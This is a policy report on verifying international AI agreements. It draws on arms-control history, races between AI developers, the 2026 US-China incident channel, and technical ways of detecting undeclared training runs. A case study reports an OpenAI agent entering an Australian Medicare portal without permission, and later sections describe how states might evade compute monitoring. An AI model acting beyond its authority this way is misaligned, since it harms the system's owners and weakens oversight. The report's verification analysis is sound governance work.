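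The Group of Scientific Experts worked on the harder problem of detecting unannounced tests. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to study how countries could pool seismic data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral states. They designed a network and ran it in worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, and again from 1995. When formal negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in 1994, the negotiators already had a design that scientists from many of the countries had operated. The 1996 treaty provides for 170 seismic stations based on that design.

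The scientists removed one reason for delaying the treaty, but they did not bring it about by themselves. They had worked for almost two decades before the end of the Cold War made serious negotiations possible. Governments could copy this approach in AI by testing monitoring equipment together in a data centre, without first agreeing on a cap. It is unclear whether they would have enough time, because few people expect frontier AI development to pause for 20 years.

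### Whether knowing a rival's progress calms a race

Two formal models suggest that more information may not be better for everyone, even when it is true. Both assume that rivals can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and that an accident by the winner would harm everyone.

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and the winner's precaution is the probability that its system causes no disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins as long as the result is safe, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams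 and with enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that it also grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

A simple case shows how. Take two teams with enmity of one, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1.

If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same level of precaution, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team raises its precaution by 0.01, its system is safer in the half of cases where it wins, a gain of 0.01 × ½. But its chance of winning falls by 0.01, a loss of 0.01 × *s*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = ½, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

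If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all precautions to try to catch up, and the stronger team takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. The chance of disaster is 40 per cent when the lead is 0.6 and 90 per cent when it is 0.1. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. Sharing this information makes the race safer only when the lead is larger than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of cases.

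But the average danger is also 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability. (Each then chooses a precaution of half its capability, and the winner's precaution averages one third.) In this case all the extra danger comes from the teams learning their own strength. Learning the rival's as well does not change the average, although it makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Governments usually know much more about their own programmes than about a rival's, so they must decide whether to reveal what they already know. For that decision, the model gives much weaker support for secrecy than its headline result implies.

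In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model races that the better performer does not always win. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory, and compare cases where capabilities are unknown, private or public. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning each other's capabilities can let rivals relax if they are far apart, but it leads them to cut corners to get ahead if they are close. Whether disclosure helps depends on which effect is larger.

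The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Armstrong and his co-authors compare informed teams with teams that know nothing, and they assume that even the slightest lead wins the race. The case against disclosure is weaker if the starting position is known and a lead is less certain to win. If performance hardly affected who won, teams would have no reason to cut corners and the information would change very little.

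Both models assume that the information is accurate and that nobody decides whether to reveal it, so they cannot show what happens when a government exaggerates, which is the problem this section began with. They do give some guidance about what to exchange. A rival can learn how close the race is from a declaration of large training runs, but learns much less about that from a warning that an AI system has escaped control. An incident channel should therefore be safer than a full exchange of data when two states are nearly level.

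### The US-China talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments started with an incident channel, which they discussed within trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, met for 12 hours in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent announced a formal AI dialogue and a line for incidents. Bessent said the next step would be to define shared protocols for critical threats. He named AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

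The Chinese account was much less detailed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Four days after the meeting, a commerce ministry spokesman called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither account described military officers or AI safety officials as leading the dialogue, whereas naval officers ran the reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

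After the summit in Washington, the two governments published texts that largely matched. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November. Matching texts are better evidence than one side's report, because either government can hold the other to the words. However, the texts are brief, and Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident".

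The two governments' accounts differed most sharply over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese text kept "AI" and that the foreign ministry, when reporters asked, said it respected the American wording. That reply neither confirms nor denies the American claim. The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the talks Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke at the White House of keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes.

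ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese readout of the summit, the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. It is unclear from the published wording whether a military AI incident would be handled through that arrangement or through the AI channel.

The Straits Times reports that in his speech of 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for "serious" incidents and said that the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. The word "serious" does not appear in the September texts. Bessent also expected an exchange of testing methods. If that means only sharing documents on good practice, it would be closer to talk than to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured the other's nuclear explosion.

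Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The fullest Chinese account is the state news agency's report, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). It records Xi's call for human control and Trump's request for cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention the understanding on military decisions.

That comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving three versions. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of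 target, while a single general's approval of a whole campaign might satisfy the last. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The leaders put other commitments in writing that day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that they issued a declaration with Putin that a nuclear war must never be fought and that the three countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. But VOA did not find the military AI understanding in any written statement. It is unverified talk, and only one party has reported it in those terms.

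Trump's announcement was vaguer. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). Back in Washington on 20 November, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. The leaders could next supply a text at their fourth meeting of the year, due in Miami in mid-December.

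### What a channel would have needed in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days after the intrusion. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

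Australia is not a party to the US-China channel, but suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the channel had been working.

Even with the channel, American officials could not have sent a warning until OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. OpenAI would then have had to tell Washington, and as Delo's report on the channel explained, no federal law obliges it to. The European Union's data-protection rules give companies 72 hours from discovery to report a breach. If Congress had copied those rules, and the channel had given Washington another 24 hours to pass the news on, Beijing would have heard between 5 August and 4 September, 6 to 36 days sooner than Australia did but at least 48 days after the intrusion. Most of the delay in this case came before anyone had anything to report, so the channel would have needed a duty on companies to monitor their agents as well as a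 deadline for reporting.

Washington would also have had to decide whether the event qualified. According to Stan, the United States proposed in New York alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. An intrusion into a health insurance portal might not meet that test, although it would easily fit the broader phrase "AI incidents" in the Chinese text. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. If the sender decides case by case, the receiver cannot tell whether silence means that nothing happened. A listed trigger, such as any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a government system, would reduce that doubt.

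The victim might notice first, as happened after the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986. Instruments in Sweden detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had admitted anything. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to report such an accident at once to the countries it may affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the release. If Chinese technicians had found the intruder on 18 June and traced it to American servers, Beijing could have used the channel to ask for an explanation. Officials in Washington would truthfully have replied that they knew of no such operation, but they would have said the same if they had ordered it.

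The unsolved problem, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, is how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel could help by obliging a government that is asked about this to preserve the company's records and hand over the relevant part by a fixed date. Chinese technicians could then check the disclosure by comparing OpenAI's log of the agent's actions with their own portal's log, entry by entry, though the disclosure would reveal something about how OpenAI runs its agents. Matching logs would establish what the agent did, but to rule out that someone had told it to do so, Beijing would also need the agent's instructions and some reason to believe they were complete.

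## Why inspection costs the inspected state something

The worry about what OpenAI's logs might reveal also applies to arms inspections. What an inspector sees to confirm that a state is complying may also help a rival attack or compete with that state.

### How much transparency a deal needs and how much it can bear

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so rarely let their rivals inspect them. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could save much of the money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

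1. A state will keep to a limit only if its rival would probably catch it cheating. The rival therefore needs some minimum of transparency. The minimum is higher if a cheat could arm quickly or if a small violation would matter a great deal. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden bomb changes more.
2. Sometimes the rival can see enough from outside, with satellites and spies. The two can then make a deal without inspections, which exposes nothing that the rival could not already see.
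3. Otherwise the state has to open up, by admitting inspectors or handing over data.
4. Opening up also exposes weaknesses, such as gaps in a base's defences.
5. If the rival learns enough, it will gain more by exploiting the weaknesses than by keeping the deal. There is therefore a maximum of transparency that the inspected state can safely bear.
6. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum in step 1 does not exceed the maximum in step 5.

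Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, if inspection exposed nothing useful, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is more optimistic than the earlier worked example, in which even instant detection could not prevent cheating if the chance of a lasting lead was good enough. The results differ because their monitoring state can offer concessions on other disputes in return for restraint, using what both sides save by not racing. A government that refused to make such concessions would face the same problem as in the earlier example.

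### Iraq, the interwar navies and the INF Treaty

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, almost always at sites tied to Saddam Hussein's safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

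Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They failed to limit air and land forces, where states could quickly convert civilian factories and call up conscripts. Britain resisted the inspections that such limits would have required. The head of its navy ministry spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France saw how low British stocks were, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

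In the INF talks, the United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile plants, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own plants. The later version gave inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides accepted this arrangement knowing that it would miss some violations.

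These are good cases, but they prove less than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races they chose to study, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can also cite espionage as a respectable excuse. The Iraqi evidence is more convincing on this point because captured tapes record the regime discussing the danger in private. In the INF case, Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they decided their generals' objections were protecting waste and incompetence. Politicians had reassessed the risk, which gives domestic politics a larger role than it has in the model.

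### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much access inspectors need. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else the inspectors will see.

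Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases. Five of these combine low distinguishability with high integration, which they call the "dead zone". States reached only one notable agreement in those five cases, the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from about 1970 | High: silos no longer resembled space launch pads | Low: few uses besides nuclear attack | SALT I, without inspections |
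| Biotechnology, since 1953 | Low: one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent | High: medicine, farming and industry all depend on it | A ban without inspections |
| AI data centres | Mixed: the building is easy to find, but its work is hard to identify | High: one cluster can serve shoppers, scientists and spies | None |

Missiles were once a harder case. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the United States demanded inspections and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change removed the need for inspections, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

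The last row of the table extends Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. They left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not classify data centres. They do predict that efforts to control military AI will fail, because the evidence of an AI system's purpose lies deep in its software and no state will show its software to a rival.

A compute threshold avoids part of this difficulty because it applies regardless of who orders the training run, so inspectors would not need to know whether the customer was military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to identify the military ones. That ban would have been easy to check but would have ruined civilian transport. A compute threshold high enough to affect only a few companies would do far less economic damage. Inspectors would still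 have to tell training from inference, though. They would also still be inside a building full of unrelated secrets, because a data centre is integrated with civilian activity, much more like a vaccine plant than a missile silo.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour, which other states can judge by its effects. But a state can then respond only after the damage has occurred, and the US-China incident channel has the same drawback.

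### Better analytics and better filters

A made-up scale of inspectors' access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anywhere at any time), helps show what new technology can and cannot do.

| Situation | Access needed for assurance | Access that security can tolerate | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| Better analytics | 0.40 | 0.30 | No |
| Better analytics, with unrelated secrets filtered out | 0.40 | 0.45 | Yes, from 0.40 to 0.45 |

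Better analytics let the monitoring state reach the same confidence from less data, so the access it needs falls from 0.60 to 0.40. But the monitoring state can also extract more secrets from the same data, so the access the inspected state can tolerate falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The gap between the access needed and the access tolerated is still 0.10. Filtering works because it lets the inspected state tolerate more access without changing how much the monitoring state needs.

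The two figures need not fall together. If better analytics had reduced the tolerable level only to 0.42, they alone would have made a deal possible. Cold War satellites were especially helpful because they let each side observe the other from outside, so neither had to tolerate anything new.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that whether a monitoring tool helps depends on "demonstrable control", meaning that the parties can limit what the tool collects and the inspected state can confirm that the limit held. Human inspectors do not allow this, because the host can choose their route and confiscate their notebooks, but nobody can show what they remember. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution does much better. Vaynman rates AI badly because neither side can be sure what an algorithm has inferred, and she expects its use in monitoring to make arms agreements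 less likely. A state may also have to reveal its own technology to prove how its tool works, so an old instrument that everyone understands can be more acceptable than a more capable one.

### Three inspections or seven

Engineers alone cannot settle the first column of that table, as the 1963 dispute over a nuclear test ban showed. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. Khrushchev worried that the inspectors would spy on the way. President Kennedy offered any reasonable protection against that in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), sent on 28 December 1962, provided that the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might also come from near a sensitive military site, and said only that the two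 sides should be able to work something out.

The two governments seem to have haggled over the number of inspections more than they calculated how many were needed. The United States had insisted on 12 to 20 a year, then lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and Kennedy complained that Moscow had not matched the reduction. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned two to four, which Dean denied. In January Khrushchev wrote that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three a year only for the sake of agreement. By April the United States was asking for seven. Better seismology may explain some of the American reduction, but not why Kennedy expected a concession in return.

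On the day Kennedy wrote his letter, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that the two sides differed only on the number of inspections (Department of State, *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*, 1962). But the joint letter from Kennedy and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, which the Department of State (1963) cabled to Moscow in April, described an impasse over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number before the procedures, while the Western leaders wanted to agree on most of the procedures first.

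They also suggested a quota covering several years. A newspaper report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described the offer as 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. It added that Khrushchev had hinted he might withdraw his own offer.

A ban does not become safe at either three or seven inspections. Suppose that 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have about a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one test in three visits, and about a 42 per cent chance in seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Scientists can calculate these odds, but governments must judge whether a 20 per cent chance of being caught would deter Khrushchev, and whether the risk of his cheating was worse than the risk of further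 testing by both sides.

### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied these disputes since at least her 1990 dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*. According to Daley's summary of her account, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some exploit the uncertainty.

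Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its success depended on the rock, the digging and any other traces the state left. Both opponents and supporters of a test ban could cite real science. Opponents assumed that everything would go well for the cheating state and argued that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the deception would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

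The official American standard also rose over time. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* traces it to Paul Nitze, who negotiated on missiles in the 1980s. He called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. During the START negotiations, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. A few stray missiles that might not matter under Nitze's definition could therefore matter under Baker's.

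Coe and Vaynman think scholars like Gallagher exaggerate the role of domestic politics. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off prevents inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. This is persuasive if hawks want a fixed level of assurance, but no level of access will be enough if they raise their demands whenever negotiators come close to meeting them. Comparisons across treaties give Gallagher some support. AMC Insights (2026) scored how intensively treaties verify compliance and, where the intensity did not match a treaty's level of risk, attributed the mismatch largely to politics.

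Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Whether the problems feed one another in AI

Daley mainly argues that, in AI, solving one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose that the chips in a data centre send a rival state regular, signed reports of how much computing they have done. The reports may also reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable its chips are. The rival can combine the reports with satellite pictures and hiring records, and can store them until it has better AI to analyse them. The laboratory's government therefore restricts the data. This makes the rival less sure that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement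 in the rival state use that doubt to demand stricter, more intrusive verification. The laboratory's government then worries even more about spying.

The damage from such a loop depends on how strongly each side reacts, which Daley does not estimate. In the table's example, the deal needs 0.40 and the inspected state tolerates 0.45. If domestic opponents raise the need to 0.42, the inspected state lowers its tolerance by the same 0.02, to 0.43, and the opponents then add another 0.02, the need reaches 0.44 and no deal is possible. But if each reaction is half as large as the one before it, the need settles at about 0.427 and the tolerance at about 0.437, which leaves room for a narrow deal. The feedback is a good reason to design agreements with a wide margin, but it does not show that agreement is impossible.

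Daley's own remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the parties to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The INF factory sensor did this for missiles.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, are more optimistic that engineers could find ways to check AI work without exposing its details. A secure processor beside each chip would check the rules locally and block forbidden computations, so the details would not have to leave the building. In some cases, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They acknowledge that such proofs still require too much computation for most AI uses. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) also points to mathematical limits on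 quick checks of some computations that rely on outside information, even when privacy is not a concern.

Cryptography is the best reply to Daley because it would interrupt the loop near its start. If the reports contained no unrelated secrets, the inspected state would have less reason to restrict them. However, a cryptographic proof protects only the data it covers, and a rival could still learn more by combining the answer "this run was legal" with the data centre's electricity use. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but points out that it does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. A regime would also need many different checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 possible mechanisms and warns that a regime is only as strong as its weakest part, so a government could not safely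 protect its secrets by dropping the check that leaks most.

A trusted third party could in principle remove the trade-off, as Coe and Vaynman accept, by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that none were spies, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gave other governments good reason to doubt this.

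Nuclear inspections offer a more encouraging precedent. Vaynman and Volpe describe how West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. West Germany accepted inspections anyway. A nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's economy or army, and West Germany benefited from showing Moscow that it was not building a bomb. An AI data centre could reveal much more, so a third party would need filters as well as a good reputation.

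In joint red-teaming, experts from both sides try to defeat a monitoring system before a treaty depends on it. This addresses the argument about adequacy more directly. Daley proposes that the testers agree in advance on what kind of cheating to simulate, disclose their funding and publish how uncertain their results are. A panel that both governments trust would handle the sensitive details. The Group of Scientific Experts did comparable work for the test ban, though over two decades.

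Small-scale testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace* reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of AI servers on which a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo, an engineering firm, builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. The paper describes no Chinese participation, without which the results would be less persuasive to the Chinese government.

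Red-teaming will also find new ways to cheat, and opponents will cite them. The tests would be more useful if the parties had already agreed how large a hidden training run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Anyone who found a new way to cheat would then have to show that it kept the system from meeting that standard before demanding more access. A later government could still ask for a stricter standard, as Baker did, but it would have to do so openly, and the other side could ask for something in return.

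## What can be checked about AI development

The size of the smallest hidden training run that inspectors must be able to find depends mainly on the agreement's threshold. Under the rule used earlier, each state must declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP before it begins. To check that a state has complied, another state has to count the first state's AI chips, look for undeclared sites, establish what the declared chips have been running, compare that with the declaration, and resolve any discrepancies.

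### How many chips a hidden run would need

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation and the time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. If 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

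100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Such a data centre would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A single chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so about 80 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips that reach it in 90 days | Chips that reach it in a year | Power for the one-year cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 80 | 0.08 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
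| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8,000 | 8 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 80,000 | 80 megawatts |

The last column assumes about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. Each tenfold cut in the threshold means inspectors are looking for something a tenth the size.

### Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

New chips are the easiest to count because so few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number when the factory joins it to its memory, then track the chip through testing, assembly into a server, sale, shipping and installation in a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues propose halting production at any factory where inspectors could not track chips this way. They note that inspectors would also have to cover China's own emerging supply chain. The records would reveal each manufacturer's output and customers. Companies already keep many of these records,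 but no international register exists.

Chips already in use are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It identified the buildings that held only 15 per cent, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work. One per cent of that million is 10,000 chips, enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary companies, and governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI could not see. But a stocktake that was 99 per cent complete would still miss enough chips for many undeclared runs.

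After the count, inspectors need to know that the chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method in which inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras. It also describes chips that report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. The method reveals only a rough location, but anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought chips would need better security before states could rely on this method.

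### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

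Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a researcher with public images. Still, 800 chips could break the declaration rule in a year, and they would draw less than a tenth of the power at which detection became reliable. A state in a hurry might gather 10,000 chips to do the same computing in a month, which satellites would be more likely to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if the state tried to hide the site, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

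Electricity records can help identify data centres if the local utility cooperates. A data centre's demand, unlike an office's, barely changes between day and night. Paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, so they can be mistaken for data centres. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. This seems right for a threshold as low as 10²⁵ FLOP, but relying on chip tracking also means that an inaccurate initial count of chips would be very hard to correct later.

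### Establishing what the declared chips ran

A declared data centre may hold 100,000 chips that run commercial services all day. Inspectors need evidence of what those chips are doing, and they can get it from the chips, the cables between them or their power supply.

Attestation takes evidence from the chip itself. When the chip starts, it checks that its software is an approved version. It then logs what it runs and signs the log with a key that should never leave the hardware, so an inspector can tell whether anyone has altered the record. Some commercial chips already have similar features, which let a cloud customer confirm that the cloud company cannot read the customer's data. Those features were designed to stop much weaker opponents than a government that has the chip in its own building and years to work on it. The state reading the log must also trust whoever designed and made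 the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering of compute among mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Scher and colleagues expect adequate versions to take two to five years to develop, plus more time to build or retrofit the chips.

Network monitoring collects evidence from network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

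1. The device computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and does not reveal what the data were.
2. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks whether the declared work would have produced those data, without showing them to the inspectors.

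If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. The operator can watch the line that carries the hashes to confirm that nothing else reaches the inspectors. An undeclared run could still take place inside the building. The device is meant to stop the run's results from leaving unnoticed through the cables, so someone must also make sure that nobody carries them out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues published only a specification, and estimated that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration model.

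Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder form of network control. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a written answer to a customer contains very little. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow connection to everything else could therefore serve customers but not usefully join a large training run. Alone, the group would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but only seven or eight months to reach 10²⁴, so this control works much better with a high threshold. It needs little new technology and no access to the operator's code, although training methods that exchange less data would weaken it.

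The most encouraging test of 2026 detected hidden AI training by measuring the electric current supplied to a chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the patterns of current when the chip was idle or doing inference, and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between permitted inference and hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies that used examples to teach programs to recognise training. Those programs were 97 and 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions but did much worse against some disguises that were not among the examples.

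Inspectors using Kimpson's method need not foresee every disguise, but they must first record a baseline that contains only permitted work. If the operator ran training during that recording, the sensor could later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything was wrong. The test also used only one chip and a very small model, with 168 million weights, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A practical system could ignore isolated alarms, because a large run would set off thousands of sensors together, but nobody has shown that this works. The declaration rule also allows smaller training runs without notice, so inspectors would still have to find out how large a detected run was.

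### Confirming the declaration

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating a sample of it, using the snapshots of a model's weights that developers save during training. They choose an interval between two snapshots, load the earlier one, repeat the declared computation on the declared data and see whether they get the later one. Suppose a company declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided into 10,000 intervals, and has falsified 1 per cent of them. Checking 300 intervals at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. This takes 3 per cent of the original compute, which would occupy 1,000 chips for about 26 days. Chips can round numbers differently, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences in the results.

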